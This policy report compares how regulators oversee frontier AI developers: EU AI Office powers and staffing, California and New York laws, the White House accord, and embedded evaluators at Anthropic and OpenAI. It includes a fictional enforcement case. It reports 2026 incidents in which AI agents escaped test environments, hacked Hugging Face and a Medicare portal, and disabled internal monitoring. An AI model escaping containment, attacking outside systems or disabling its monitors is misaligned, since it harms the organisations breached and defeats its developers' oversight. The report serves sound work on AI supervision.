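The following table compares the rules in Gujarat with the two Facebook orders.

| | New rules in Gujarat | Facebook, 2012 order | Facebook, 2020 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Random | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with approval from the FTC and the board committee |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | By Facebook | By Facebook |
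| Repeat checks by someone else | On a random sample | Not required | Not required |
| Extra pay for accuracy | In the second year | No | No |
| Instructions to the assessor | Measure pollution | Certify that controls work | Test independently and identify gaps |

The 2020 order improved the assessor's instructions and protected it from dismissal, but left the way it was chosen and paid largely unchanged. The FTC could bring future orders closer to the Gujarat model by drawing the assessor at random from three or four qualified firms and requiring the company to pay a fixed fee into an account it does not control. Even a pool that small would weaken the assessor's incentive to please the company, because doing so could no longer win it the next contract. State legislators who require audits of AI developers must also decide how the auditors are chosen and paid.

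Repeat checks would probably be the easiest feature to add, because the FTC would need to retest only a sample. Suppose an assessor has wrongly passed six of 61 controls. If FTC staff retest ten at random and recognise any errors among them, they have a 68% chance of catching at least one. The assessor would know about the retests in advance, and so would have a reason to check all 61 controls more carefully.

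However, retesting existing controls would not reveal a risk that none of them covers. If Facebook had no adequate control over what developers did with data after collecting it, a second assessor working through management's list of controls could also have missed Cambridge Analytica. To find such a gap, an assessor needs the company's incident reports, complaints from users and staff, and enough freedom to investigate risks that the list does not cover.

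## The European AI Office and providers of general-purpose AI models

The European AI Office supervises companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of tasks, and other businesses build them into their own products. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and only the Commission can enforce the EU's rules for these models, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). The AI Office can appoint its own experts to examine a model, whereas the FTC relied on an assessor that Facebook had selected.

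The AI Act of 2024 requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

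### From a complaint to a fine

Norvane, a fictional developer with annual revenue of €4 billion, sells a model that writes software. Its monitoring system is meant to flag customers who use the model to prepare cyberattacks, but it skips requests submitted in bulk. A security company in Lyon that has built a product on the model notices the gap. On September 7, 2026, it complains to the AI Office under Article 89(2) of the AI Act, which gives businesses that build on another company's model the right to file complaints.

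The Office first asks Norvane for information under Article 91. Such a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Norvane replies that its monitoring covers all customer traffic.

The Office doubts this and turns to Article 92, which lets it evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with Norvane about testing and safeguards before it demands access (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows the demand to cover the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model.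 The Commission can ask for at least as much access as Norvane's own employees have. It can also make Norvane switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing.

An independent expert sends the model 500 requests for help with an attack, 250 in the ordinary way and 250 in bulk. Norvane's monitoring flags 231 of the ordinary requests and 4 of the bulk requests.

Under Article 93, the Commission can now require Norvane to comply with the Act or reduce the risk. In an extreme case, it can require Norvane to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Norvane offers to extend its monitoring to bulk requests by March 1, 2027. Article 93(3) lets the Commission make this commitment binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. If the danger had been urgent, the Commission could have kept the model off the market with an interim order, based on a preliminary finding of a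 breach.

Norvane also gave a false answer in September, so the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine under Article 101. It sends Norvane its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Norvane, that is €120 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that ignore requests or refuse access. Mondaq applies the 3% limit to those breaches too, which matches Article 101 as adopted.

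Suppose Norvane persuades the Commission that the false answer was an honest mistake, and the Commission closes the proceedings in April 2027. Under Article 6 of the procedural regulation, closure means that the Commission sees no grounds for a fine, whether or not anyone has confirmed that the repair works. The Commission can reopen the case if the measures prove ineffective or Norvane breaks its commitments, but Article 6 doesn't require anyone to check for either.

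In June 2027 Norvane launches a new interface for automated agents, and its monitoring does not cover that interface either. The root cause is that Norvane's product teams can launch interfaces without telling the safety team. Norvane has kept its commitment, which covered only bulk requests. To prevent this, the Office would have had to ask, before it accepted the offer, why the monitoring had missed the bulk requests, as the examiners at Larkfield Systems should have done.

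Unlike the NRC, the Office has no inspectors on site. Mondaq describes powers to enter premises and interview people, but only for AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), not the models inside them. The Office also supervises a system if the same company makes both the system and the model, so it could perhaps enter a developer's offices to inspect a chatbot and learn something about the model while there.

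### What providers tell the Office

The Office learns about most weaknesses from the companies themselves. Many have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write down how they manage severe risks and to give the Office a report on each model. They must also report serious incidents and reassess the risks afterwards.

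Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust, while companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions.

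This gives companies a reason to sign, but whether a company has signed is a poor indicator of how risky its models are. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and both reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A supervisor that spends most of its time questioning companies that haven't signed could overlook the ones that build the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on those few developers.

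Providers' own reports also have gaps. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on a May 2026 incident in which its models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing.

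That last problem is the hardest to solve with reporting rules. A fine may persuade a company to report what it knows, but to learn more than that, the Office must check how well the company monitors its own systems. It could compare a sample of a provider's internal logs with the incidents the provider reported, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution measurements.

The Office has opened three other channels, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Employees and contractors of AI companies can report anonymously through a whistleblower channel and answer follow-up questions in a secure inbox. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider, as the company in Lyon did. Members of the public can also file complaints, but they must identify themselves and cannot report breaches of the rules for general-purpose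 models. The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable for finding dangerous weaknesses, because most of the evidence is inside the companies.

### What the scientific panel can trigger

The Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts on June 1, 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. The Office can start an evaluation if it finds a provider's answers insufficient, and the panel gives it a second way to start one.

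According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model or require measures. It can also classify the model as a systemic risk, which places extra duties on its provider. A third of the panel's members (20 people) can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the Office may refuse.

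Panel members can carry out evaluations themselves. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but does not choose one. This protects independence much better than the Facebook orders did. But Christoph points out that few people outside the companies are qualified to assess the most capable models. If many of them have recently worked for a developer, the Commission may have to choose between experienced experts and independent ones.

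On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control and AI systems that help build better ones, according to the European Commission. The Commission's page about the panel does not mention a qualified alert. The incidents were already public by then, so the Office did not need an alert to learn of them, but an alert would have strengthened the case for an evaluation.

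### Counting the staff

The published staff figures conflict because they come from different dates and some include unfilled jobs. In the clearest breakdown, a Commission official told Soares at the end of July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for those two teams, rather than 72.

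Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit may have shrunk slightly just before its new powers took effect, or the two counts may treat temporary staff differently.

The Office began enforcement with about 72 people in its two main units. That figure excludes the "additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies" reported in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), because the Commission had only proposed those posts and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis similarly reports that the Commission expected about 40 more positions in the two units during 2027.

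Around September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, for a total of about 160. By July 2026, seven months after that deadline, it had grown by roughly 20 people, after allowing for departures. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* still gave a figure of around 125 in October 2026. Adding the 38 or 40 new posts to that figure gives a total near 165, while adding them to the July 2026 count gives about 183.

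It's harder to count technical staff separately from lawyers and policy officials. Virkkunen said that most people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit has just over 40 people, so that could be as few as about 21. The Commission also recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in 2024, but some may have left since, and others may work outside the safety unit. The compliance unit presumably employs many of the lawyers, but the published figures don't show how many.

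Touzet counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, though that figure may cover the compliance unit alone. In August the Office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, or about one company for each of those people. One person could probably read a company's reply but would struggle to verify it too.

### How many people the Office needs

Two outside estimates suggest that the planned expansion is too small. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200. If the Commission fills all 38 new posts, the two units will have about 110 people, roughly 50 fewer than Pour Demain's minimum and 90 fewer than Voss's.

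Christoph gives Pour Demain's figure without the workload assumptions behind it, so it is safest to treat the figure as a rough indication. The number of staff needed depends heavily on how often the Office tests models itself. Reading a provider's report on a model might take two people one week, while testing the model with access to its weights might take a team several months.

Virkkunen defended the Commission's capacity in her parliamentary answer by citing the safety unit's technical skills and support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, called the rules "fully fit for purpose", but critics were also complaining about the number of people who apply them. The Commission partly conceded this point when it requested the 38 posts to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks".

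### Pay, nationality and slow hiring

The Office has trouble filling the posts it already has, so more funding would not solve the whole problem. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered salaries equivalent to between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer. EU staff pay little tax, so these are good salaries by most standards, but technical employees at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The EU's rigid pay scales leave the Office little room to offer more.

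The Office can hire only EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance its hiring across the EU's 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists is very small and that many of them prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. Britain's AI Security Institute, which can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, had about 90 technical staff in August 2025. At least two people had moved there from the AI Office that year.

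Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The clearest example is the search for a lead scientific adviser, who helps the Office test and evaluate models. Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant around September 2025, and Politis reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, at the end of July 2026. The Office therefore spent most of its preparation for enforcement without its senior scientist.

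The new posts in the compliance and safety units are contract positions. Contract staff in the Commission's departments can normally stay for no more than six years. This may suit a researcher who wants to spend a few years in government, but the Office could lose people just as they have learned how a particular developer works, as the FAA did at United and SkyWest.

Britain's institute also had more money, starting with £100 million while the AI Office had €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. The AI Office could ease its budget problem by charging providers for supervision, as the EU already does with critical suppliers to banks.

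### The first requests for information

The Office first used its new powers on August 24, 2026, about three weeks after receiving them. One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after its release. It also asked what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, which is a sensible way to find out whether a company fixes faults that others find.

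The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name any recipients. She said some developers had received no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to answer. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. This is a gentle but reasonable start for a new supervisor that needs to learn how each provider works.

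The Office was also following up the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, a Commission official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests were an escalation because, unlike the voluntary exchange, they carry penalties for false answers.

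On November 6 the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. About four months after the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the Office still lacked these basic facts. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that staff were still analysing the answers to the earlier requests.

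Virkkunen's remarks in November suggest that the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. She said that the first actions are always requests for information and that it is "also possible" to open investigations. Some reports, such as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), nevertheless say that the EU "is investigating" both companies. The Commission can request information, evaluate models or require measures without first opening formal proceedings.

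The Commission moved at a similar pace under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A lack of fines by November 2026 is therefore little evidence that the AI Office will be a weak supervisor. It would be more worrying if the Office had not evaluated any model independently after a year.

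Getting access to models may be an obstacle. The EU needed months to obtain Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, following US export control orders, and an EU official told The New Indian Express that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access requested under Article 92. But if the US government forbids a company to share a model, the company may have to break either US or EU rules.

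### Models that escape during testing

The incidents also raised a legal problem. Several of the models broke into outside systems while their developers were still testing them, but the AI Act covers companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Four members of the European Parliament argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase".

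The Commission rejects this, but its statements about when the rules apply differ. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

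The official's version is the weaker basis for supervision. Under it, the Office could act after a model had broken into a European company, but could not check beforehand whether the test environment was secure. The Commission seems to want more than that, since Constantin says its first requests asked providers whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. A provider could refuse to answer about an unreleased model and take the matter to court. Until a court decides, the Office depends partly on whether providers are willing to answer questions about the stage at which this summer's incidents occurred.

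### Little public information about repairs

The Commission has published almost nothing about what happens after a provider replies. Regnier said the rules had already made companies give information to regulators, but he declined to provide details. The public doesn't know how many weaknesses the Office has recorded, what the companies have promised to repair, or by when. The Commission also hasn't said whether OpenAI ever filed the missing report on the RubyGems incident.

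Some secrecy is justified, as with the reports on banks' technology suppliers, and the Commission must protect trade secrets it obtains in proceedings. But it could publish totals without naming anyone, such as how many findings are still open, how many are past their deadline and how many recurred after being closed. The AI Office would find it much easier to collect these figures from the start than to assemble them later from spreadsheets, as FDIC staff had to do for the GAO.

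The Office will also need a rule about what counts as a repeat finding when models change every few months. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed a problem, or that they have shut down one model and now use another. If the Office records the weakness against the old model, it could close the finding when the company shuts that model down, even if the company tests the new one in the same insecure environment. Recording the weakness against the company's testing procedure would keep the finding open until somebody had checked the procedure.

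## American and British oversight of frontier AI developers, and the incidents of 2026

No American authority continuously supervises OpenAI or Anthropic, two American companies whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but can only advise. Instead of supervision, the two countries have state reporting laws, testing by agreement, a one-page accord with the White House, and lawsuits after something has gone wrong.

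### What developers must tell the states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which otherwise deals with disasters such as wildfires. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

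California's law defines an incident narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both, called the result a mistake.

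Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the provision, which requires a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. Because the agency reads only a summary the developer wrote of its own assessment, it knows even less than the FTC staff who read PwC's reports on Facebook.

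The public will see even less, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES will instead publish an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, bars Cal OES from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The law defines incidents so narrowly that the summary for 2026 could record no loss of control, even though OpenAI admitted to more than 80 cases that year.

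A developer that breaks the law risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general must seek in court, according to O'Melveny. The EU could fine Norvane, the invented developer in the previous section, up to €120 million.

Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring while developers train and evaluate their models. That would fill an important gap, but it would help a supervisor only if developers also had to report what they find.

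New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes closer to supervision. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The department supervises banks and insurers in the state, so the office will have colleagues who know how to follow up on findings.

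Other state measures concern auditors. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In California, SB 813 as introduced in 2025 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, giving them a reason to seek certification and perhaps to look for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, making it easier to exclude bad ones, and would have given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

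### Institutes that test and an accord that relies on companies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute both test models by agreement with the developers. Neither can require access or order a fix, so when they find a weakness and report it, they depend on the developer to act. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

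On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
- an external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

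The accord resembles the FTC's 2020 order against Facebook, which also relied on an outside assessor and a board committee. But the FTC can reject Facebook's assessor, and a court can punish Facebook for breaking the order. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

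The promises had no dates until December 3, when administration officials met the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31 too.

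Dates are an improvement because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date. The order is odd, however, because the auditor may arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Those standards are also internal. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her question is fair, although her company sells such assessments and she therefore has an interest in stricter rules for them.

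Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials on October 4 to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of its vice chairs. The FTC is separately investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. Ferguson has promised to enforce existing laws strictly, and has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

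The FTC investigation is compulsory, which makes it stronger than anything in the accord. It could also lead to a consent order and years of monitoring, as the FTC's investigation of Facebook did. But an investigation starts with suspected misconduct and concerns what a company has already done. After the Cambridge Analytica revelations, the government took 16 months to sue.

The following table compares the public bodies.

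| Body | What it can do | Access to developers | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receive reports and summarise them | Developers' written reports | An extra task for an existing agency |
| California's attorney general | Investigate, sue and seek fines | Subpoenas | Eight lawyers, besides the attorney general, named on the complaint against OpenAI |
| New York's new office | Assess developers and publish annual reports | Developers' reports, from 2027 | Part of the Department of Financial Services |
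| CAISI | Test models and advise | By agreement | Part of the Commerce Department |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and advise | By agreement | About 90 technical staff in August 2025; started with £100 million |
| FTC | Investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Compulsory testimony and documents | About 40 people on privacy and data security in 2019 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal policy and report on AI | Meetings with companies | Senior officials who have other jobs |

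The British staff figure is more than a year old and the FTC's is more than seven years old, so they give only a rough idea of capacity. The access column matters more, because the bodies with the technical skill to test a model need the developer's permission to do so. The bodies that can compel answers are law enforcement agencies, which usually act after the harm has occurred.

### Who discovered the incidents

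The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, 2026, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's incident report of August 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI over the attack, in which hundreds of agents had taken part. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

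OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, one day after identifying its own agents as the source, so a stricter reporting deadline would hardly have sped up the announcement. The delay came earlier, in the week between the end of the attack and that discovery.

The delay was much longer in Australia. SBS News reported in September that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The intrusion into a Medicare portal happened on June 18 and was disclosed 84 days later, on September 10.

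The intrusion also came 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so OpenAI would have had that time to secure its test environment if it had noticed the intrusion at once. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. No court has tested that allegation, but the 23-day gap shows why a supervisor would want to hear about the first escape even if it did little harm.

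Anthropic has had similar incidents. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported that month. Any breach that occurred in April was therefore made public at least 91 days later. Google has also disclosed cases.

A short reporting deadline would not necessarily have shortened these delays. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that one has occurred. A developer that takes 80 days to notice an intrusion and reports it two days later has complied with both. The FTC's 2020 Facebook order has the same weakness. Deadlines are still useful because they stop a company from delaying its report once it knows about an incident, but they give it no reason to look harder for incidents.

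Monitoring by the developer may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a month later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A supervisor that reads only the developer's alerts could therefore miss the most important incidents.

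OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the best available figure, but it's hard to interpret. An agent that briefly reached an outside website and a swarm that attacked a company might each count once. The total also includes only the cases OpenAI knows about, so a developer with better monitoring could report more incidents than a more dangerous rival.

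### The promised repairs and California's lawsuit

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on ways to intervene quickly (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The company says it has since strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified affected organisations and published its own technical report and an independent one (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

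Publishing two reports is more than most of the providers in earlier sections did voluntarily. But an examiner could not test a claim like "more isolated", and nobody in the American or British governments is responsible for deciding whether OpenAI has finished a repair. Unless somebody sues, the finding is closed for both governments once the company declares its test environments secure.

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August, and his office served a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky.

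The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the state's subpoenas as "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of the full set of incidents. This is one side's account, and 48 days is a short time to produce records of 80 technical incidents. Still, a list of dates and affected organisations should not take that long, and the European AI Office was asking for much the same facts in November.

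OpenAI replied that California seemed to be picking on one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The disclosures by Anthropic and Google support its claim about other developers. But other companies having the same problem does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI told the public it had strict controls and constant oversight when it did not.

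If Bonta wins, a court order could give California something close to supervision of OpenAI, including mandatory repairs and penalties for failing to make them. But the order would take time to obtain, apply to no other company and risk becoming outdated, like Facebook's 20-year order.

### Anthropic's six resident evaluators

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These "embedded evaluators" are the nearest thing American AI developers have to resident inspectors, although they work for private organisations and have no official powers.

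Only 33 days after the pledge, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

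The publication terms are unusually good for an arrangement that a company designed for its own oversight. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the text. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have made concessions in the negotiations.

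Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the first, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier can publish without approval but still see less than METR does. One reason to start new partners in the first tier is that a careless evaluator could leak dangerous information. But Anthropic decides who advances to a higher tier, so an evaluator that wants more access has a reason to please the company.

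METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and computing credits (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). It therefore avoids the most obvious conflict of interest that paid assessors have. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But its resident team still depends on Anthropic's permission, because it can't do its work without access.

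Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its six independent evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

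METR's team is less than half the size of the group of 15 supervisors assigned to SVB, though it can concentrate on a few risks and doesn't have to check consumer compliance or capital ratios. The more important difference is that METR, unlike bank examiners, cannot escalate if Anthropic doesn't fix a problem METR has found. It can publish its findings, which may embarrass Anthropic into acting.

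### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took longer and offered less. On September 22 it published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before the findings were published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that attackers cannot exploit a fault before it is repaired. The delay becomes a problem if the company can extend it whenever a repair is late.

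On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The table shows what each will do, according to OpenAI, the assessors and press reports.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; contact with approved staff |
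| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) | Covers one run |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

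These are serious tasks, and all four organisations have relevant skills. Apollo will test OpenAI's claims that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that no model attempted this during internal use. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests themselves, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will get some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

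Critics object that this is not the access Altman promised. In an NPR report, republished by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

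The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another condition, which bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour, and the right to report a refusal is a real safeguard. But employees are less likely to say something if they know the company will review it before publication. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. All three objected to the new terms.

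OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but a less convincing account of Altman's September promise, which he did not describe as a goal for later.

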